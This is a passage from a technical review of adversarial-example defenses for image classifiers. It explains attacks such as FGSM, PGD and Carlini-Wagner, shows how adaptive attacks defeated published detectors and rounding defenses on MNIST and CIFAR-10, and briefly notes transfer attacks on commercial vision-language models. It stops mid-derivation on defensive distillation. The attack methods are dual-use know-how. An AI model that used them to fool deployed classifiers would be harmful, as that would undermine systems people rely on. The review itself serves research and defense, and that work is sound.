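# Adversarial-example defenses that passed small benchmarks and later failed, and what they teach about scaling up safety methods

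## What is an adversarial example, and what counts as a defense?

An adversarial example is an input, most often an image, that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. Between 2015 and 2020, researchers proposed many defenses, and peer-reviewed papers reported high accuracy under attack for many of them. Much of that accuracy disappeared within months. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked nine defenses accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and reduced the accuracy of six to between 0% and 9%.

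Authors and reviewers could miss this mostly because of how people measure robustness, so the definitions matter more here than usual.

An image classifier takes a picture as a list of numbers, usually between 0 (dark) and 1 (bright), with one number per pixel for a grey image and three for a colour one. It computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. For an image $x$ with true label $y$ and prediction $f(x)$, an adversarial example is an image $x'$ that is close to $x$ but for which $f(x') \neq y$. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong answer, which is harder.

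### Distance, budget and attacker

"Close" needs a number, and most of this literature uses one of two distances. The maximum-change distance, written $\ell_\infty$, is the largest change to any single pixel value. The Euclidean distance, written $\ell_2$, squares the change at every pixel, adds the squares up and takes the root:

$$\|x'-x\|_\infty = \max_i |x'_i - x_i|, \qquad \|x'-x\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (x'_i - x_i)^2}.$$

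The two measures can give very different distances for the same change. In a greyscale image of 28×28 pixels, turning one pixel from black (0) to white (1) gives a distance of 1 under both measures. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives a maximum change of only 0.1 but a Euclidean distance of 2.8.

The perturbation budget, $\varepsilon$, is the maximum distance the attacker may move an input from the original. A common choice for small colour images is to let each pixel value change by at most 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 of the 256 brightness levels. A robustness figure is meaningless without the distance measure and the budget.

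Neither distance accurately measures how similar two pictures look to a person, and a real attacker need not keep either one small. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) acknowledge this in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* but still defend testing with small bounded changes, arguing that a model that fails against them will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker. But passing the bounded test does not show that a model would withstand a more realistic attack.

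The budget is one part of the threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may do. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and knows the defense. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the weights, so they either query the model and observe its answers or build adversarial examples on another model and try them on the target. Adversarial examples often transfer this way, even between networks of different design. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) showed that such transfer still works against commercial vision-language models. A model that withstands every white-box attack within a given budget also withstands every black-box attack within it, because a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, but a model that withstands every black-box attack may still fail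 against a white-box one.

### Robust accuracy, and why a failed attack proves little

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under the worst change the budget allows:

$$\text{robust accuracy}(\varepsilon) = \Pr_{(x,y)}\big[\, f(x') = y \ \text{ for every } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon \,\big].$$

The "for every" condition is hard to check. One can estimate ordinary accuracy by running the model on a few thousand test images and counting the correct answers, but each of those images has too many changed versions to test them all. Even if every pixel of a 28×28 image could only go up by $\varepsilon$, go down by $\varepsilon$ or stay the same, that one image would have more than $10^{374}$ variants. Random sampling does not help much either. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random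 trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

So researchers search for a bad $x'$ instead, and an attack is a method for doing that search. If the attack finds one for an image, the model is not robust on that image. If it fails, either no adversarial example exists within the budget or the search missed it. The accuracy that remains after an attack is therefore only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Suppose one attack fools the model on 300 of 1,000 images and a second fools it on 950. The first shows that robust accuracy is at most 70%, and the second shows that it is at most 5%. Both bounds are correct, but the first is too loose to be informative.

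Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, make the same point in terms of loss, the number that training reduces, which is large when the network is wrong. The loss on ordinary test data is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss. The loss under a particular attack is always biased in the defense's favour, and they call the gap between the true worst-case loss and the measured loss the model's "obscurity" to that attack. A high score can therefore result from either a strong defense or a weak attack. The gap can be large even for widely respected attacks. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) reports two attacks on the same MNIST classifier that gave upper bounds on its worst-case accuracy more than 22 percentage points apart.

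An easy improvement is to run several attacks and count an image as safe only if all of them fail. This gives a tighter upper bound on the model's robust accuracy, though still only an upper bound.

### Three standard attacks

Most attacks use the same method as training, which is to compute gradients of the loss. A trainer uses the gradient with respect to the weights to adjust the network, while an attacker uses the gradient of the same loss with respect to the pixels to find whether brightening or darkening each pixel will make the network's answer worse.

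*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which uses that gradient once to move every pixel by the full budget in the direction that increases the loss: $x' = x + \varepsilon \,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x,y))$. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$ on handwritten digits, it raised the error rate of a simple linear classifier to 99.9%. FGSM takes very little compute, but it relies on the gradient at the original image remaining accurate a full budget away. Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody meant it as a strong test of a defense, though people used it as one.

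Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each. If a step leaves the allowed region, the attack moves the image back to the nearest allowed point, which for the maximum-change distance means clipping each pixel. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made one version standard with *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. It starts from a random point within the budget, and the evaluator can restart it many times. They ran it from $10^5$ starting points on each of several images, found that the final losses clustered tightly, and conjectured that no other attack based on gradients alone would do much better. Their evidence came from the networks they examined, so it may not apply to a network whose gradients are useless.

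Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, turned the problem around and looked for the smallest change that works. In its Euclidean version their attack picks a target class $t$ and minimises

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\!\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big),$$

where $Z$ holds the raw class scores, or logits, before the network converts them into probabilities. With $\kappa = 0$ the second term stops falling as soon as the target class wins, and a larger $\kappa$ yields a more confident mistake. A binary search finds a good value for $c$. Using logits is less of a detail than it looks. For one loss built on the probabilities, the average gradient was about $2^{-20}$ at the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the nearest adversarial example, so an attacker who starts from the original has almost nothing to follow.

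### Why small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues offered an explanation simple enough to check by hand. Take a linear model that computes a score $w \cdot x$ from 784 pixels and decides between two classes by the sign. Let the weights have an average absolute size of 0.02, and let the attacker change each pixel by at most $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The best attack raises pixels with a positive weight and lowers those with a negative one, or the other way round, so that every change pushes the score the same way:

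$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = 784 \times 0.02 \times 0.1 \approx 1.57.$$

If the score started at 1, which is 73% confidence in a logistic model, it falls to about −0.57, or 36% confidence. This flips the prediction, although no pixel changed by more than a tenth of its range.

Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If each pixel goes up or down by 0.1 with equal probability, the changes mostly cancel. The average shift is zero and, with all weights of size 0.02, the typical shift is about 0.056, or one twenty-eighth of what the attacker achieves. So a model can be robust to noise and still be highly vulnerable to attack. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on images with random noise, it still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise.

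The sum also grows with the number of pixels while the budget per pixel stays fixed, which should make anyone uneasy about moving to larger images. (The weights usually shrink as inputs grow, so the growth is slower than the formula suggests.)

Deep networks are not linear, and how far the linear explanation applies to them is disputed. Carlini and Wagner found that the target class's logit rises almost in a straight line between an image and its adversarial version, with a correlation above 0.9. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the FGSM direction crosses more bends in the network's function than a random direction does, and treats this as a refutation of the linear explanation. The two findings may be compatible, since a function with many small bends can still look straight overall. Either way, many small aligned changes to the input can still add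 up to a large change in the output.

### Kinds of defense

The most ambitious defenses try to classify adversarial examples correctly. Some clean up the image first or add randomness to the network. Adversarial training instead generates adversarial examples against the model as it trains and teaches it the right labels for them. Mądry and colleagues write the aim as a min-max problem over the model's weights $\theta$:

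$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big].$$

The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the change $\delta$ that raises the loss most, and the trainer solves the outer minimum by choosing weights that keep the loss low even under that change. If one could solve the inner problem exactly, a low enough final loss would guarantee robustness to these changes. In practice, training uses an attack to approximate the maximum, FGSM in the early work and PGD in the work of Mądry and colleagues, so the upper-bound problem also affects training. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, note that a network trained against an attack that often fails to find adversarial examples will not resist a stronger attack.

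Detectors have the more modest aim of recognising and rejecting adversarial examples, without having to find the right label. The attacker then has to fool both the classifier and the detector with the same image. A detector that rejected every image would stop every attack but be useless, so its evaluation has to include how many ordinary images it rejects.

Certified defenses come with a proof that no change within the budget alters the prediction on a given input. The share of test inputs that are correctly classified and carry such a proof is a lower bound on robust accuracy. If that share is 40%, and 60% of inputs are still classified correctly under the best attack, robust accuracy is between 40% and 60%. Carlini and colleagues observed in 2019 that certification techniques mostly worked only on networks designed for them, and that the best uncertified defenses had far higher estimated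 robustness. They also stressed that a certificate holds only for the specific inputs someone has checked.

### Adaptive attacks

Without a proof, confidence in a defense depends on how hard someone has tried to break it. The test that counts is an adaptive attack, which Athalye and colleagues define as one constructed after the defense is fully specified, by an attacker who knows how it works and is restricted only by the threat model. If the defenders then change the defense, they need to test it against a new attack.

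An adaptive attacker works out why the standard attack fails against a defense and fixes it, often by writing a new loss function. Against a detector, for example, the loss has to reward images that fool both the classifier and the detector. Running PGD with its default settings does not count as an adaptive attack. PGD's designers tuned it on ordinary networks, and a defense that alters the network may stop it by accident.

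Security researchers have assumed since the nineteenth century that an attacker knows a system's design. Under Kerckhoffs' principle, a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except a key, which is easy to replace if it leaks, unlike the design. Carlini and colleagues allow a defense to keep a secret if the defender can replace it easily and an attacker cannot extract it through queries. Fresh randomness on each input meets this standard, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtraction. They apply the same standard when researchers have no attacker in mind and only want to know a model's worst case, because a weak search would also underestimate how badly the model can fail.

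### The three datasets

Nearly all the claims in this literature rest on three image datasets. Carlini and Wagner (2017) describe the two small ones, MNIST and CIFAR-10, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. The large one is ImageNet. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) warn in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that people use this name for both a full set of about 14 million images and a subset with 1,000 classes. In work on adversarial examples, it generally refers to the subset.

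| Dataset | Images | Classes | Numbers per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 70,000 grey handwritten digits, 28×28 pixels | 10 | 784 |
| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 colour pictures of objects such as trucks and airplanes, 32×32 pixels | 10 | 3,072 |
| ImageNet (subset) | 1,281,167 training and 50,000 validation photographs of varying size | 1,000 | 268,203 at 299×299 pixels, the input size of the widely used Inception v3 network |

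Researchers start with small benchmarks mainly because they require less computation. An attack with 1,000 steps on 1,000 images takes a million gradient computations, and each takes far longer on a large network with large inputs. Adversarial training with PGD runs several attack steps at every weight update. Proving robustness takes even more computation and is often infeasible even for networks of modest size. Athalye and colleagues attacked the full MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets but only 1,000 random images from ImageNet.

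A small dataset is useful for finding out quickly that an idea does not work, but much less useful for showing that one does. Athalye and colleagues call MNIST a much easier task than CIFAR-10, and ImageNet a much harder one, and warn that defenses tested on different datasets are therefore difficult to compare. What counts as an error also depends on the dataset. Among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman hardly counts as a failure, so they required the attack on ImageNet to produce a randomly chosen wrong class.

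## Why did defenses that worked on handwritten digits fail on other images?

Several defenses that worked on MNIST stopped working altogether on CIFAR-10 because they relied on peculiarities of the digit images, such as the black border around every digit, that photographs do not share. CIFAR-10 is harder than MNIST, but that difference alone would be expected to make a defense only somewhat less effective.

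Much of the evidence concerns detectors. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner attacked ten detectors from seven recent papers, using the version of their own attack that minimizes the Euclidean size of the change to an image. Seven of the detectors came without code, so Carlini and Wagner rebuilt them.

### Ten detectors and three attackers

The attackers differ in what they know. A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know there is a detector and attacks only the classifier. A perfect-knowledge attacker has the detector's parameters and mounts a white-box adaptive attack. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the scheme and how the defender trained it but has neither the trained detector nor the same training images, so this attacker trains a copy on other images and relies on attacks against the copy transferring to the original.

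A detector that misses zero-knowledge attacks has already failed, since the attacker isn't trying to avoid it. Six of the ten detectors did significantly worse against these attacks than their designers had believed. All ten failed against attackers with perfect knowledge of the detector. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. Carlini and Wagner measured robustness by the average Euclidean distance between an image and its adversarial version, which was 2.05 for an undefended MNIST network.

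These defenses failed partly because the original papers used weak attacks. Metzen and colleagues built a detector that reads a CIFAR-10 network's inner layers, and it caught 99% of examples from simple attacks such as FGSM. Against a stronger attack, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and also rejected 28% of ordinary images. A harder dataset did not guarantee a sound test either. Li and Li evaluated their detector on ImageNet, but against a stronger attack on MNIST, its first stage detected only 62% of adversarial examples, with 37% false positives.

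But we have to look at the images to explain why a detector would stop a particular attack on MNIST and miss the same attack on CIFAR-10, because a weak attack can't account for the difference.

### What the detectors were detecting

The clearest case is a detector based on principal component analysis (PCA), which rewrites an image as a weighted sum of fixed patterns, ranked by how much their weights vary across the training images. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, noticed that adversarial images had unusually large weights on the low-ranked patterns, which contribute little to ordinary images. Their detector used only the variance of those weights.

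Carlini and Wagner reproduced the effect on MNIST and traced it to the pixels near the edge of the image. MNIST digits sit in the middle of the frame, so those pixels are almost always exactly 0. The lowest-ranked patterns therefore consist almost entirely of border pixels, and the last 74 of the 784 account for less than $10^{-30}$ of the variance in the training set. A typical attack makes some border pixels slightly positive, which increases the weight on those patterns, so the detector was in effect checking whether the border was still black.

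CIFAR-10 pictures don't have the blank border that surrounds MNIST digits, and Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between adversarial and ordinary images on CIFAR-10. Hendrycks and Gimpel had reported a difference there too, but they had used FGSM and a simple iterative attack, so their result probably depended on the choice of attack. Even on MNIST, an attacker who knows about the detector can avoid changing the low-ranked patterns it checks, and Carlini and Wagner produced undetected adversarial examples this way.

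Kernel density estimation looked more principled. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, worked with the network's last hidden layer, where images of one class tend to lie close together, and expected adversarial examples to land in the sparse regions between classes. If $h(x)$ is the layer's output for an image and $X_t$ is the set of training images with the predicted label $t$, the score is

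$$\text{density}(x) = \frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{s \in X_t} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|h(x)-h(s)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

and the detector rejects any image whose score is too low. Combining this score with a second one, Feinman and colleagues reported that in some cases their detector would rank an adversarial image as more suspicious than a harmless one at least 90% of the time, and they called performance good on a range of datasets.

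The density score did help on MNIST. To get past it, Carlini and Wagner added a penalty to the attack's loss for any image with a below-median density. This raised the average distance from the original image from 2.05 to 3.81, where people begin to notice that something is wrong with the digit. On CIFAR-10 they didn't need a special attack. When they compared each test image with its nearest adversarial example, the adversarial one had the higher density 80% of the time. Changing the threshold can't fix this, because a detector that rejects low scores will tend to reject the original before the adversarial image.

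Carlini and Wagner suspect that the method is essentially a nearest-neighbour classifier that uses a neural network to measure how alike two images are. Such a classifier labels an image according to the training images most like it. Similar methods were already known to resist attack fairly well on MNIST, which seems plausible because two handwritten sevens have far more in common than two photographs of trucks.

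Other detectors learned the difference from examples. Grosse and colleagues added an eleventh class for adversarial images and retrained the whole classifier, while Gong and colleagues trained a separate network to tell adversarial from ordinary images. On MNIST these caught 98.5% and 98% of zero-knowledge attacks, including attacks on images that neither network had seen. On CIFAR-10, catching 70% meant rejecting 40% of ordinary images as well. If one input in a hundred were adversarial, fewer than 2% of the images such a detector rejected would be real attacks. (The designers had not claimed that either method worked on CIFAR-10.)

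In this case, even the MNIST result was misleading. With perfect knowledge of the defense, Carlini and Wagner beat both detectors every time, and the average distance from the original images rose only to 2.26 and 2.31. Their attack worked nearly as well with limited knowledge. They split the training data in half between attacker and defender, and examples made on the attacker's copy of the network fooled the defender's network 98% of the time, at a distance only 4% greater than without the defense.

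### A detector that did better on CIFAR-10

Defenses don't always do better on MNIST than on other images. The other score that Feinman and colleagues proposed caught 75% of zero-knowledge attacks on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. It uses dropout, which switches off a random part of the network. The defender runs the same image through the network many times, with different units off each time, and rejects the image if the answers vary too much.

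This defense was also the hardest of the ten to break. Carlini and Wagner first attacked the classifier and detector merged into a single function, as they had done with the trained detectors. The detector still caught 60% of the results, and a less persistent evaluator might have reported that as a success for the defense. They found that the merged function varied over too wide a range for their attack to balance it against distance from the original image. They replaced it with the ordinary attack loss, averaged over many copies of the network with random units switched off. If an image fools every copy, the network gives the same wrong answer whichever units are off, so the variation that the detector measures disappears. The new attack succeeded 98% of the time.

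With dropout, the distortion an attacker needed on MNIST rose to 3.68. Carlini and Wagner call this the largest increase among the ten defenses, although they report 3.81 for kernel density estimation. On CIFAR-10, the required distortion rose about fivefold, to 1.1, which is still too small for anyone to see. They explain that randomness forces the attacker to find examples that work on many networks at once, and that on CIFAR-10 such examples need about four times the distortion of ordinary ones. A researcher who tested dropout only on MNIST would therefore have underrated it relative to density estimation, which is another reason to test on more than one dataset.

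### Rounding the pixels

MNIST makes adversarial examples easy to classify correctly, as well as easy to detect. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues showed this in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) with a defense that takes one line of code. It replaces every pixel below 0.5 with 0 and every other pixel with 1 before the network receives the image.

On MNIST, an attacker is usually allowed to change each pixel by at most 0.3. A pixel that starts below 0.2 or above 0.8 can't cross 0.5, so it still rounds to the same value. The attacker can change the rounded value only of pixels that start between 0.2 and 0.8. In an average MNIST image, over 80% of the pixels are exactly 0 or 1, and only 6%, or about 47 of 784, lie in that middle range.

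Tramèr and colleagues put the rounding step in front of a network trained without adversarial examples and tested it with a white-box, iterative FGSM attack. The error rate was at most 11.4%, which is about as good as that of the MNIST network Mądry and colleagues had produced with much more effort through adversarial training.

The 11.4% figure depends on the strength of the attack used to measure it, and rounding hinders gradient attacks because a small change to most pixels has no effect on the output. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, later tried many more attacks on a network that they had both trained and tested on rounded images. Its accuracy fell to 64% at the same budget. The two networks differ, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but rounding probably protects less than the first figure suggests.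 It still protects a lot, since the same attacks reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to 0%.

Much of this robustness disappears when the attack goes even slightly outside the threat model. Tramèr and colleagues rotated each digit by 20° before running their attack, and accuracy dropped to 65% for both the rounding network and the network of Mądry and colleagues. Without an attack, error on rotated digits stayed below 5%, so rotation alone doesn't explain the drop. When they also flipped five random pixels per image, accuracy fell below 50% for both networks. Rotation probably contributed by blending neighbouring pixels into greys, which gave the attacker more mid-range pixels to exploit.

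Removing the intermediate shades from a photograph of a cat would also remove much of the cat's visible detail. Tramèr and colleagues knew of no cleaning step for ImageNet as simple as the one for handwritten digits, and they suggest that this may be why white-box robustness is so hard to scale.

### How much more data robustness needs

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, modeled the contrast between nearly binary images and other images mathematically. They compared two artificial datasets on which ordinary learning is equally easy, and asked how many training examples a robust classifier needs on each.

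In the Gaussian model, an example has a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$ and $d$ coordinates, which play the part of pixels:

$$x = y\,\theta^\star + \sigma g, \qquad g \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I), \qquad \|\theta^\star\|_2 = \sqrt{d}.$$

A typical entry of $\theta^\star$ has size about 1. The noise $\sigma$ can be as large as a small constant times $d^{1/4}$, so in high dimensions each coordinate alone is almost uninformative, and the classifier has to add up many of them. The learner multiplies each of its $n$ training examples by its label, averages the results to get a weight vector $\hat w$, and predicts the sign of $\hat w \cdot x$.

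One training example is enough for ordinary accuracy. The useful part of $\hat w \cdot x$ is $\theta^\star \cdot \theta^\star = d$, while the largest noise term is typically about $\sigma^2 \sqrt d$, a small constant times $d$. Schmidt and colleagues prove that the error is at most 1% with high probability.

Now let an attacker move every coordinate by up to $\varepsilon$. As with the linear classifier in the previous section, the best attack reduces the score by $\varepsilon \sum_i |\hat w_i|$. With few training examples the entries of $\hat w$ are mostly noise of size about $\sigma/\sqrt n$, so the attacker removes roughly $\varepsilon d \sigma / \sqrt n$. The classifier survives only if this is smaller than $d$, and therefore only if

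$$n \gtrsim \varepsilon^2 \sigma^2 \approx \varepsilon^2 \sqrt d.$$

The noise in the weights does little harm on ordinary inputs, where its effects mostly cancel out, but an attacker can choose a change to the input that makes all of those effects add up.

Schmidt and colleagues show that if $n$ is below a constant times $\varepsilon^2 \sqrt d / \log d$, *every* learning algorithm has an expected robust error close to one half, no better than always giving the same answer. Let $\bar z$ be the best estimate of $\theta^\star$ after seeing $n$ examples. When $n$ is small, the examples pull this estimate only slightly away from zero, so every entry of $\bar z$ fits within the attacker's budget. The attacker subtracts $\bar z$ from positive examples and adds it to negative ones. To anyone with only those training examples, both classes then look like the same cloud around zero. The same fixed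 change to each class works on all classifiers, which gives a simple picture of why adversarial examples transfer.

The theorem leaves its constants unspecified, so it gives the ratio between data requirements but not the number of photographs needed. At a fixed perturbation budget, the requirement grows in proportion to $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. Going from the 784 inputs of a handwritten digit to the 268,203 of a 299×299 colour image therefore multiplies the data requirement by about 18.

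The Bernoulli model is closer to MNIST. Every coordinate is exactly $+1$ or $-1$, and it agrees with $y\theta^\star_i$ with probability $\tfrac12 + \tau$, where $\tau$ is at least a constant times $d^{-1/4}$. As before, one example is enough for ordinary accuracy, but a linear classifier needs on the order of $\sqrt d$ examples, up to a logarithmic factor, to be robust. Now suppose the classifier first replaces each coordinate with its sign. If the attacker must change each coordinate by less than 1, then $+1$ stays positive and $-1$ stays negative, so this step restores the original image exactly, and one example is enough for robustness too.

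Thresholding cannot do this in the Gaussian model, where coordinates can take any value. Wherever the threshold is, some coordinates lie within $\varepsilon$ of it, and the attacker can push them across. The lower bound applies to every learning algorithm, including those that threshold, so no choice of threshold avoids it.

Schmidt and colleagues then tested the prediction on real images. They replaced the first layer of an MNIST network with a fixed pair of thresholding filters. The network needed far fewer training examples to become robust, and with ordinary training alone it came close to the best published robustness at a perturbation budget of 0.1. On CIFAR-10, thresholding filters made no significant difference. The researchers conjecture that thresholding, whether designed or learned, explains why many defenses succeeded on MNIST.

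Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 also showed the gap between training and test accuracy that one would expect if there were too little data. Under attack, the network classified nearly all its training images correctly but only 47% of test images, compared with about 87% of test images without an attack. On MNIST, accuracy under attack (robust accuracy) was around 90%, with little difference between training and test images. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, Schmidt and colleagues found that ordinary accuracy stopped improving with far fewer examples than robust accuracy did.

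This doesn't prove that CIFAR-10 networks lack robustness because the dataset is too small. Two overlapping Gaussian clouds are a very crude stand-in for photographs, and a large gap between training and test accuracy could have other causes. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (2020) analyses similar Gaussian and Bernoulli models and finds that extra examples can at first widen the gap between a robustly trained classifier and an ordinary one, before narrowing it. Comparing the two models supports a firmer conclusion, that equally learnable datasets can differ enormously in how hard it is to be robust on them.

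### Classifiers that model the whole image

If MNIST robustness comes from simple tricks with binary pixels, a classifier that learns what digits look like might be better. Schott and colleagues tried this with a method called analysis by synthesis (ABS). Earlier defenses such as Defense-GAN used a generative model, which learns to produce realistic images, to clean up an input before an ordinary classifier labelled it. ABS replaces the ordinary classifier with ten generative models, one per digit, and labels an image according to which model can produce the closest match.

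ABS has a generative model for each digit, which turns a short code into a picture of that digit. For every image it classifies, ABS tries 8,000 random codes per class, takes the best one and improves it with 50 steps of gradient descent. The class score depends mainly on the squared distance between the image and the best picture found, with a penalty for unusual codes. If an attacker moves the image by a small Euclidean distance, its distance to any picture changes by at most that amount, so the scores cannot change sharply. Schott and colleagues used this to derive a lower bound on how far an attacker must move an image to change its predicted class.

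The ABS evaluation used a large collection of attacks and counted an image as safe only if every attack for the given distance failed. It limited attacks by Euclidean distance, by the maximum change to any pixel, or by the number of pixels altered. A variant called "Binary ABS" rounds the pixels before classifying the image.

| Accuracy on MNIST | No attack | Euclidean distance 1.5 | Maximum change 0.3 | 12 pixels changed |
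|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1% | 8% | 0% | 19% |
| Network on rounded images | 98.5% | 3% | 64% | 38% |
| Adversarially trained network (Mądry and colleagues) | 98.8% | 35% | 88% | 0% |
| ABS | 99.0% | 80% | 8% | 78% |
| Binary ABS | 99.0% | 39% | 77% | 82% |

Schott and colleagues claimed state-of-the-art robustness for their approach under all three distances, but this is true only if the results of its two versions are combined. Plain ABS is excellent under the Euclidean distance but has nearly no robustness to a maximum change of 0.3. Binary ABS is robust to that change, but rounding alone already gets a plain network to 64%, and Binary ABS loses half of the Euclidean robustness. At 0.3 it also trails the adversarially trained network, though Schott and colleagues point out that the order reverses at 0.35. They also claim that many of the adversarial examples that fool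 ABS look to a person like something halfway between two digits, which is roughly how one would want a classifier to fail.

Because of the search, nobody can compute ABS's gradients in the usual way, and its designers acknowledged that this might give it an unfair advantage in the evaluation. They designed an attack specifically for ABS, but under the Euclidean distance it was weaker than two general-purpose attacks. It left 85% accuracy, and each of the others left 83%. ABS was guaranteed to resist changes only up to an average distance of 0.69, far below the median of 2.3 at which attacks succeeded, so a better attack could succeed with much smaller changes. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) reprinted the ABS results for comparison and labelled them upper bounds.

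On CIFAR-10, a preliminary version of ABS reached only 54% accuracy even without an attack. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that Binary ABS doesn't apply to colour images and that a separate model and search for each class would be hard to scale. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, ABS would have to try eight million codes to label one photograph.

Because accuracy was poor, it remained unclear whether a better generative model would have been robust. Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) came closer to answering this in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*. They used a generative model that gives the exact probability density of an image under each class and also trained it to classify, reaching 99% accuracy on MNIST and 84% on CIFAR-10. The model can also serve as a detector by rejecting images to which it assigns a low density.

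There is a theoretical reason to doubt that this defense can be made safe. Suppose nearly all images of class A lie in a thin shell around a ball and a few lie inside the ball, while class B has even fewer images inside and the rest far away. A slightly inaccurate model spreads class A evenly over the shell and the ball. In 3,072 dimensions, a shell 1% as thick as the ball's radius has more than $10^{13}$ times the ball's volume, so the model gives class A almost no probability inside the ball and labels that region B. An attacker can then move almost any class-A image slightly inward and get the wrong label. The move makes the image *more* probable under the model, so a detector that rejects improbable images will not catch it. Fetaya and colleagues prove that this can happen to about half of all images even when the model is arbitrarily close to the true distribution.

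Whether the defense seemed to carry over from MNIST to CIFAR-10 depended heavily on the attack. Fetaya and colleagues adapted two attacks to fool the classifier and detector together. Carlini and Wagner's gradient attack succeeded in 14% to 17% of attempts on MNIST and only 3% to 6% on CIFAR-10, under a much smaller budget. The boundary attack uses only the model's decisions. It starts from a real image of the wrong class and moves step by step towards the image under attack, staying on the wrong side of the decision boundary. It succeeded 0% of the time on MNIST and 100% of the time on CIFAR-10.

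To find out why, the researchers blended pairs of real images from different classes in varying proportions. An image halfway between a 3 and a 7 is a grey smear, and the MNIST model assigned such smears low probability. Every blend passed the detector in only 0.5% of 1,487 pairs. On CIFAR-10, every blend passed in all 1,179 pairs, and the model rated the blends, on average, slightly more probable than real photographs. The detector meanwhile rejected 21% of genuine test images.

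Fetaya and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the label reveals about an image. Knowing that a digit is a 7 is enough to guess most of its pixels, but knowing that a photograph shows a cat doesn't reveal where the cat is, how it is sitting or what is behind it. A label with ten possible values carries at most 3.3 bits of information, while describing a photograph takes thousands, so training a model to describe images well does little to make it distinguish the classes.

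They tested this explanation by replacing the black backgrounds of MNIST digits with greyscale patches of CIFAR-10 photographs. The model still classified 98% of the digits correctly, but it now assigned blends of two images at least as high a probability as real images, as it had on CIFAR-10. The experiment tested blends, not attacks, so it doesn't directly show that the boundary attack would have succeeded on this dataset. It does rule out colour, image size and the difficulty of telling the classes apart as necessary causes, because only the background had changed.

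## How can a defense stop gradient attacks without being robust?

The detectors that relied on the black border of MNIST digits failed on photographs, which have no such border. Another kind of false result, called gradient masking, can arise on any dataset. Nearly all strong attacks follow a gradient, so a defense that ruins the gradient will stop them even if it leaves every adversarial example in place.

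Multiplying the weights and biases of a trained network's last layer by 100 stops many gradient attacks that worked on the original network, without making it any more robust. Every class score becomes 100 times larger, so the highest score is still the highest and the network gives every image the same label as before. Its adversarial examples are therefore unchanged. The attacks fail because the gradient they follow has become too small for the computer to store. Nobody proposed this as a defense, but a prominent early defense did something very similar by accident.

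### Defensive distillation

A classifier turns its class scores, or logits, into probabilities with a function called softmax. A version with an adjustable "temperature" $T$ gives class $i$ the probability

$$F_i(x) = \frac{e^{Z_i(x)/T}}{\sum_l e^{Z_l(x)/T}},$$

where $Z_i(x)$ is the logit for class $i$. Ordinary networks use $T = 1$. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even, and a lower one pushes them towards 0 and 1.

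Distillation began as a way to shrink networks, by training a small one to copy the probabilities of a large one. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, kept both networks the same size and used the procedure as a defense:

1. Train a first network at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Record the probabilities it gives for each training image. A badly written 7 might get 60% for "7" and 40% for "1".
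3. Train a second network at the same temperature, with these probabilities as its labels.
4. Set the temperature of the second network back to 1 and use it to classify new images.

They hoped that the softer labels would keep the second network from fitting the training images too tightly. They also had an argument about gradients. The effect of pixel $j$ on the probability of class $i$ is

$$\partial_j F_i = \frac{F_i}{T}\Big(\partial_j Z_i - \sum_l F_l\,\partial_j Z_l\Big),$$

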